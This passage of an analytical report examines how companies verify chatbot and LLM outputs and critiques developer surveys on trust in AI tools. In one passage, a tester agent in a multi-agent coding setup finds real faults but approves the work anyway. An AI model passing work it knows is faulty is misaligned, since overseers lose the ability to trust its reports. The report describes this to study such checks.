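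Yelp, a local business review site, avoids some risks by deciding in advance which questions the model may answer freely. Its support chatbot, described in May 2026, sorts questions into five groups. It gives fixed replies to questions about cancellations and reviews because mistakes could have financial or legal consequences. For general questions, the model answers from about 370 help articles, and software checks the reply for safety, length and valid links.

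The model often invented web addresses, so the software now accepts a link only if it appears in one of the retrieved articles. This link check is an exact comparison and needs no second model, but it doesn't test the rest of the reply. The search finds the right article among its top five for about 94% of test questions. For the rest, the model may not receive it. Yelp reports that the new chatbot had twice the resolution rate of its old menu-based one in an A/B test, but the test measured the whole chatbot rather than the checks alone.

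In health care, the software can often repair a draft because the source material contains the right answer. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* (2025) describes a product that writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. One model flags unsupported claims and generates an explanation for each. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro, so the system changes the drug in the draft to Lexapro. The clinician reviews the note before it enters the patient's record.

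Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The test included claims the company had deliberately altered, which may be easier to catch than natural errors. Abridge does not report a false alarm rate. Its second system could also dismiss some of the detector's correct objections, so the share of errors it repairs may be below 97%.

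*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that output checks identified hallucinated content with more than 95% accuracy. If fewer than 5% of outputs contained hallucinations, a check that flagged nothing would also be more than 95% accurate, so a buyer would also need to know what share of hallucinations the checks caught and how often they flagged sound outputs.

When software can't repair an answer, it matters how a company involves a person. At DoorDash, a human agent takes over the conversation. In some of the systems that Pan and colleagues studied, an expert instead approves or rejects what the AI agent proposes, which is more like the experiments in which people accepted wrong advice. A person who takes over can start from the courier's question, although the chatbot's earlier statements may still influence the answer.

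Handover also requires staff and a way to send each case to the right team. In the two-stage example, the firm would stop 230 of 10,000 replies, which would take an employee about eight hours to handle at two minutes each. At LinkedIn, the share of test cases sent to the correct team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%, so nearly a third still went to the wrong one.

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of questions within its scope, and the Government Digital Service rates 90% of its answers as accurate, up from 76% in its earliest test. Better models account for part of that increase, so it doesn't measure the effect of the guardrails. If the 88% and 90% rates apply to the same questions, about 79 in every 100 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Many of the inaccurate answers cover only part of the question. GOV.UK Chat can't yet pass users to government staff.

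| Product | What happens to risky or doubtful output | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp's chatbot | Fixed text replaces generated answers on some subjects | A wrong answer could be costly |
| DoorDash's courier support | The system retries or a person takes over | Few replies fail, and staff are available |
| Abridge's clinical notes | Software corrects or deletes the claim | The transcript supplies the facts, and a clinician reviews the draft |
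| GOV.UK Chat | The system blocks the answer, or gives a partial one where guidance is incomplete | Users can't yet reach staff through it |
| LinkedIn's support assistant | Evaluators score conversations, and the team changes or restores the instructions | Products and help articles change constantly |

Monitoring gives little protection when a company or public body examines very few outputs. The British Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports, based on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests, that subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. In an earlier pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and later sampling found a higher rate.

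The group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, but its concern is easy to illustrate. If 900 of 10,000 summaries were faulty, a random check of 0.3% of the summaries would include about three of the faulty ones. A large enough random sample can help estimate the error rate, but nearly every applicant with a faulty summary would depend on the official noticing the mistake.

### Checks that teams cut back

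A useful check can stop being worth its cost when the model improves. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which one Claude agent plans an application, another builds it and a third tests it by using it. The system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, though it attempted a much more ambitious application. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, but the engineer could play the game the system produced.

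In early runs, the tester found real faults but approved the work anyway. The engineer read its records for verdicts he or she disagreed with and rewrote its instructions several times.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer moved testing from after each stage of building to the end. The tester had become "unnecessary overhead" for tasks that the model could handle reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The engineer's first attempt to simplify the system had removed too much at once and made the results worse, so later attempts removed one part at a time.

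Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on LinkedIn's evaluation. Without the groundedness score, agreement with human labels fell from 87% to 76%, but without the completeness score it fell only to 86%. A difference of one percentage point on 100 conversations is too small to justify keeping a score. The team kept the completeness score as a separate measure, which may still help engineers see why a reply failed.

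To decide whether to keep a blocking check, the delivery firm could store each draft reply with the check's result and have people label a random sample. This wouldn't expose couriers to any extra faulty replies. Suppose 60 of 2,000 sampled drafts are faulty, and the check stops 48 of them along with 97 sound ones. The firm would then know that about 3% of drafts are faulty, and that the check catches about 80% of those and wrongly stops about 5% of sound drafts. DoorDash's accounts omit all three rates. If a better model later made faults so rare that nearly all the stopped drafts were sound, the firm might block flagged replies only when they are about pay and use the check to monitor the rest.

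## Surveys of developer trust and what they show about adoption

DoorDash, LinkedIn and Shopify describe their own checks, but a few companies' accounts can't show how common such checks are or why teams add them. Surveys reach far more people, though most ask developers about the AI tools they use to write code, and small changes in how a question is worded can change the results by tens of percentage points.

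### What developers said in 2026

Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its latest annual survey, and 14,304 of the respondents answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| When respondents trust the output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
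| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents trust AI's output to some degree. The same answers give lower totals under stricter definitions of trust. Only 6.6% trust it with important decisions, and 22.9% trust it for many tasks. Adding the people who trust it for low-risk tasks gives 39.2%.

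The total depends mostly on how one counts the 48.0% who trust output they can easily verify. Some of them may check everything and so not rely on the output at all, while others may trust it because they could check it, but never do. Stack Overflow's summary describes this group as trusting AI only for low-risk tasks, but the answer they chose doesn't mention risk.

In the same survey, 93% of 13,945 respondents said it was at least somewhat important that AI tools cite their sources, and 52% said it was very important. Stack Overflow presents citations as the way users verify answers, but these figures measure only how important people consider them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people seldom looked at the citations. Stack Overflow also has its own interest in citations, because it licenses its users' answers to AI developers and wants AI products to credit them.

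### Why the rise from 31% to 87% is not a trend

Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys asked different questions, so the rise from 31% to 87%, which Stack Overflow calls a huge increase, may not mean that developers trust AI more. The earlier survey (Stack Overflow, 2025) asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". A developer who tests all AI code because she finds it is often wrong could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026. Stack Overflow's totals would count her as newly trusting AI, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

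The two questions also seem to have reached different people. In 2025 almost everyone who answered the question about using AI also answered the one about trust, and 21.5% of them did not use AI tools. In 2026 only 0.5% chose the answer for people who were unsure or didn't use AI. Non-users probably trust AI less than users do, so having so few of them in 2026 would raise the total even if nobody's opinion had changed.

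The 31% is itself puzzling, because Stack Overflow has published several figures for trust in 2025:

- The results table gives 3.1% who highly trust AI's accuracy and 29.6% who somewhat trust it, which makes 33%.
- Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%. These figures match the "somewhat trust" answers alone (40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025), except that 29.6% would normally round to 30%.
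- In an interview for McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive said "about 30 percent".

The origin of the 31% is unclear. It matches the trust reported by developers with more than ten years' experience (31.1%). It also matches the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024 (31%), as reported in the 2025 press release (Stack Overflow, 2025). If someone copied the number from there, the comparison is between trust in one year and distrust two years earlier.

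The press releases contain other slips. In the release from Stack Overflow (2023), the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI tools is 48% in the headline but 42% in the text. The 2025 release reports that 75.3% of users "don't trust AI answers". Stack Overflow had actually asked respondents when they would still want another person's help if AI could do most coding, and 75.3% ticked "When I don't trust AI's answers". Someone who trusts nearly every answer could tick that too. The answer tables are a more reliable source for these surveys than the press releases.

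### Use and trust from 2023 to 2025

The survey wording was more stable in the three years before 2026. The figures for use come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The figures for trust come from each survey's results, including Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) and *2024 Developer Survey* (2024).

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Who answered the trust question |
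|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | People who used AI tools or planned to |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | Apparently, current users only |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | Users and non-users |

Use of AI tools rose every year, but trust fell only in 2025. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the roughly 37,600 who had said they used AI tools, so only they seem to have been shown the question. In 2025 non-users saw it too, so part of the ten-point fall comes from asking a more sceptical group.

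According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in the 2025 survey. Daily users were 47.1% of respondents and weekly users were 17.7%, so together they account for roughly 28.4 percentage points (0.471 × 49 + 0.177 × 30) of the 32.7% of all respondents who trusted AI. Occasional users and non-users account for the other 4.3 points.

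About 42% of AI users trusted the output if all 4.3 points came from occasional users, and about 36% if none did. Trust among users therefore fell by between 1 and 7 points from 43% in 2024, assuming Stack Overflow defined trust the same way throughout.

The same doubt applies to the rise in distrust from 30.4% to 45.7%. If every non-user had expressed distrust in 2025, only about 31% of users would have expressed it, almost the same as the year before. That assumption is extreme, and some of the rise is probably real. But the popular account that developers used AI more and more while trusting it less rests largely on comparing two different groups.

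The 2024 survey already had a neutral option, "neither trust nor distrust", which 26.6% of respondents chose. Stack Overflow's own retrospective is therefore wrong to suggest, as another explanation, that the 2025 survey introduced one.

Among people surveyed in the same year, those who use AI more also trust it more. The same pattern appeared in February 2026, when Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 of its users with questions it designed with OpenAI. Lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI for 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Experience may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more. Daily users may also have work that suits AI.

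Developers may still use a tool they distrust if its mistakes are easy to find. They can ask for a function, run it and throw it away if it fails. Using the tool takes more effort when the mistakes are harder to see. In 2025, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

### Which tasks developers hand over

Trust may affect what developers use AI for more than whether they use it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that among people who develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on.

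This fits the answers about trust. A developer can quickly judge code in a familiar area and discard a bad first draft without harm, whereas a bad deployment can reach customers before anyone notices. But the survey doesn't show that distrust causes the difference. Many developers never deploy or operate production systems themselves, and some employers forbid using AI for that work.

The 2025 survey gives a higher figure for resistance, but it leaves out anyone who was willing to use AI for every task. Respondents sorted a list of tasks into groups such as "currently mostly AI" and "don't plan to use AI for this task". Of the 25,349 people who put at least one task in the second group, 76% put deployment and monitoring there. That is about 19,200 people, or 57% of everyone who answered the survey's question about using AI. Among everyone who sorted the tasks, the share who didn't plan to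 use AI for deployment and monitoring lies somewhere between 57% and 76%.

Developers also use AI for deployment and monitoring more than they used to. In 2024, 4.5% of those who answered the question about tasks did so. In 2025, about 11% of AI users used it for most or part of this work, by a rough calculation from the published percentages. The 20% in 2026 also includes operating and troubleshooting, so some of the latest increase comes from the wording. But the use of AI for this risky task apparently more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, when reported trust fell. Better tools or pressure from employers could explain that increase without developers trusting AI more.

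Use of AI agents has also grown quickly, from 31% of respondents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 59% in its smaller survey in April 2026.

### The same year with a different scale

Trust was much higher in the 2025 survey by DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations build and release software. The survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025). Of these, 90% used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated (Google Cloud, 2025). The other 70% trusted it at least "somewhat", more than twice the 33% in Stack Overflow's survey.

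Much of the gap probably comes from the surveys' different answer scales. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) offers five answers: "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" and "a great deal". Someone with mixed feelings will tend to choose the middle answer, "somewhat", which counts as trust. The middle answer on Stack Overflow's scale is neutral and doesn't count as trust. Stack Overflow's published answers for 2025 leave 21.6% of respondents unaccounted for, presumably the neutral ones. Counting them as trusting would raise Stack Overflow's figure from 33% to 54%.

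DORA also asked about the quality of AI-generated output at work, which includes emails and meeting notes as well as code, but Google Cloud describes the result as trust in code. The samples differ too, because DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) describes an annual survey of people in technical "and adjacent" roles, not only developers.

TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that 39.2% of respondents to DORA's 2024 survey trusted AI "a little" or "not at all", while 87.9% trusted it "somewhat" or more. These figures can't both be right, because they add up to 127.1%. DORA (2024) confirms the lower one, reporting that 39% had little or no trust.

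The most likely explanation is that the 87.9% also includes people who answered "a little". If so, 12.1% answered "not at all", 27.1% answered "a little" and 60.8% trusted AI at least somewhat. The comparable figure for 2025 is 70%, so trust in AI would have risen by about nine points in DORA's surveys during the same year that it fell by ten points in Stack Overflow's.

DORA's rise is also hard to interpret as a trend, because the question changed. The questionnaire for the 2024 data, published as DORA's *Survey Questions*, asked about AI-generated code in development work, while the 2025 question was broader. People may well trust a model more to summarize a meeting than to write a program, so the change in wording alone could have raised the figure.

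DORA doesn't treat incomplete trust in AI as a problem. DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) compares AI to Stack Overflow, since developers have to verify and refine the answers they get from either. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that trusting AI completely "would be wrong". On this view, a developer who says she trusts AI "somewhat" may be using it as she should.

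Surveys also use the word "rely" loosely. DORA asked how much people had relied on AI in the previous three months, which measures how much they used it. A developer who generates all her code with AI would answer "a great deal" even if she tests every line before accepting it. DORA did ask separately how much effort people put into critically evaluating AI's responses.

### Sonar's 96%

Sonar, which sells software that checks code for faults, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 96% of them don't fully trust AI-generated code. This figure includes everyone who did not "completely agree" with a statement of trust, so it groups developers who mostly agreed with those who don't trust the code at all. Few careful engineers would completely agree that any source of code, including their colleagues, is always right.

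Only 48% completely agreed that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). Since 96% did not fully trust the code, at least 48% of respondents neither fully trusted it nor completely agreed that they always check it. Some of them may check nearly every time, since "completely" and "always" are both strict words, but stated distrust should not be taken as proof of checking.

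Sonar has a commercial interest in publicising both numbers, because distrust and missing checks are both reasons to buy its product. It also recruited some of its respondents from its own user community, according to *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). People who already use a code checker may worry more than average about faulty code.

In the same survey, the distrust did little to discourage use. Of the developers who had tried AI coding tools, 72% used them every day, and respondents estimated that AI had generated or assisted with 42% of their code.

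### Who answers these surveys

With 14,304 answers, random variation would move Stack Overflow's 48.0% by less than one percentage point in either direction. The larger uncertainty comes from who chose to respond. According to the methodology page of Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), the company recruits mainly through its own site, emails and social media, so its most engaged users are the most likely to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives the same warning about all the surveys since 2023.

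Recruiting respondents through Stack Overflow's site could skew the survey's results about AI. The company reports that 64% of people now visit less often for simple questions, while 16% visit more often to check where an AI's answer came from. The survey may therefore never reach developers who have moved entirely to chatbots, and it is more likely to reach those who use the site to verify AI answers.

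As an invented example, suppose half of all developers still visit the site regularly and 30% of them trust AI, while the other half have moved to chatbots and 60% of them trust it. The true share of developers who trust AI is 45%. If regular visitors are nine times as likely to answer the survey, the survey result will be 33%, however many people respond.

The number of survey responses has also fallen, from about 90,000 in 2023 to 65,437 in 2024, more than 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. If the people who stopped responding differ from those who stayed, the averages will change even if no individual's opinion does. A change in the mix of countries could also look like a change in trust, because 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools in 2025, compared with 22% in Germany.

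Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow made two further changes to its survey in 2026. It changed the question about using AI and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. A chart of all four years therefore combines slightly different questions and groups, even if it shows only AI use.

### From coding tools to products

Surveys of trust in coding tools cannot show how teams treat the outputs of the products they build. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, reads the results as showing that developers treat AI as "a fast, fallible collaborator" and verify its work themselves. They can do this because they see the code first. When a delivery firm's assistant replies to a courier, nobody at the firm sees the reply before the courier does. An engineer who trusts AI output when she can easily verify it may therefore use a coding agent all day and still insist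 on a groundedness check for the assistant.

Few of the respondents were describing products like that one. Of the 12,301 people who told Stack Overflow in 2025 what they used agents for, 84% named software engineering and 11% named customer service support.

In 2024, Stack Overflow asked developers what challenges their companies or teams faced with AI coding assistants and other generative tools. The most common answer was distrust of the output, at 66%, followed by the tools' lack of knowledge about the team's own code, at 63%. About 32% said they lacked the right policies. Respondents could choose several answers, so distrust wasn't necessarily the main problem for everyone who chose it.

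In 2025 the survey asked 28,930 people how far they agreed with statements about AI agents.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I am concerned about the accuracy of agents' information | 87% |
| I am concerned about the security and privacy of data | 81% |
| The cost of some platforms is a barrier | 53% |
| Agents can be difficult to integrate with existing tools | 46% |
| Learning to use agents well takes significant time and effort | 43% |
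| My company has strict rules against using them | 28% |

The top two concerns correspond roughly to hallucinations and personal data leaks. But concerns don't always prevent adoption. A team worried about accuracy can still launch, with or without checks, and a company rule can stop a project even when its developers have no worries. The survey by Pan and colleagues comes closer to measuring obstacles, but few of its respondents ranked their challenges.

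Stack Overflow also asked people who build or use agents which tools they had for observability, monitoring or security. Of the 2,689 who answered, 43% used Grafana with Prometheus, 13% LangSmith and 9% Langfuse. Engineers use Grafana and Prometheus to track things like errors and response times in software of all kinds, while LangSmith and Langfuse record and evaluate what language models write. These figures aren't adoption rates for verification layers, because people with no such tool had little reason to answer, and teams that have a monitoring tool may not use it to check whether answers are right.

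A survey connecting trust with checks would need to include questions about which checks teams run on their product's output, whether each check can block a reply, and what made the team add it. DORA's survey would be a natural place for these questions because its 2025 questionnaire already includes one about whether people are adding AI features such as chatbots to their main product.

The answers might not show a simple link between distrust and checking. An engineer at the delivery firm who distrusts the model may add a groundedness check, or may persuade the firm not to launch the assistant at all, in which case a survey of live products would miss her. If she adds the check and sees it stop wrong promises of full pay, she may then report more trust than an engineer elsewhere who has no checks. Others may add a check because a lawyer or a customer demanded it, whatever they think of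 the model. Researchers couldn't separate these cases by asking only about current trust and checks. They would also need to ask what people thought before they added the check.
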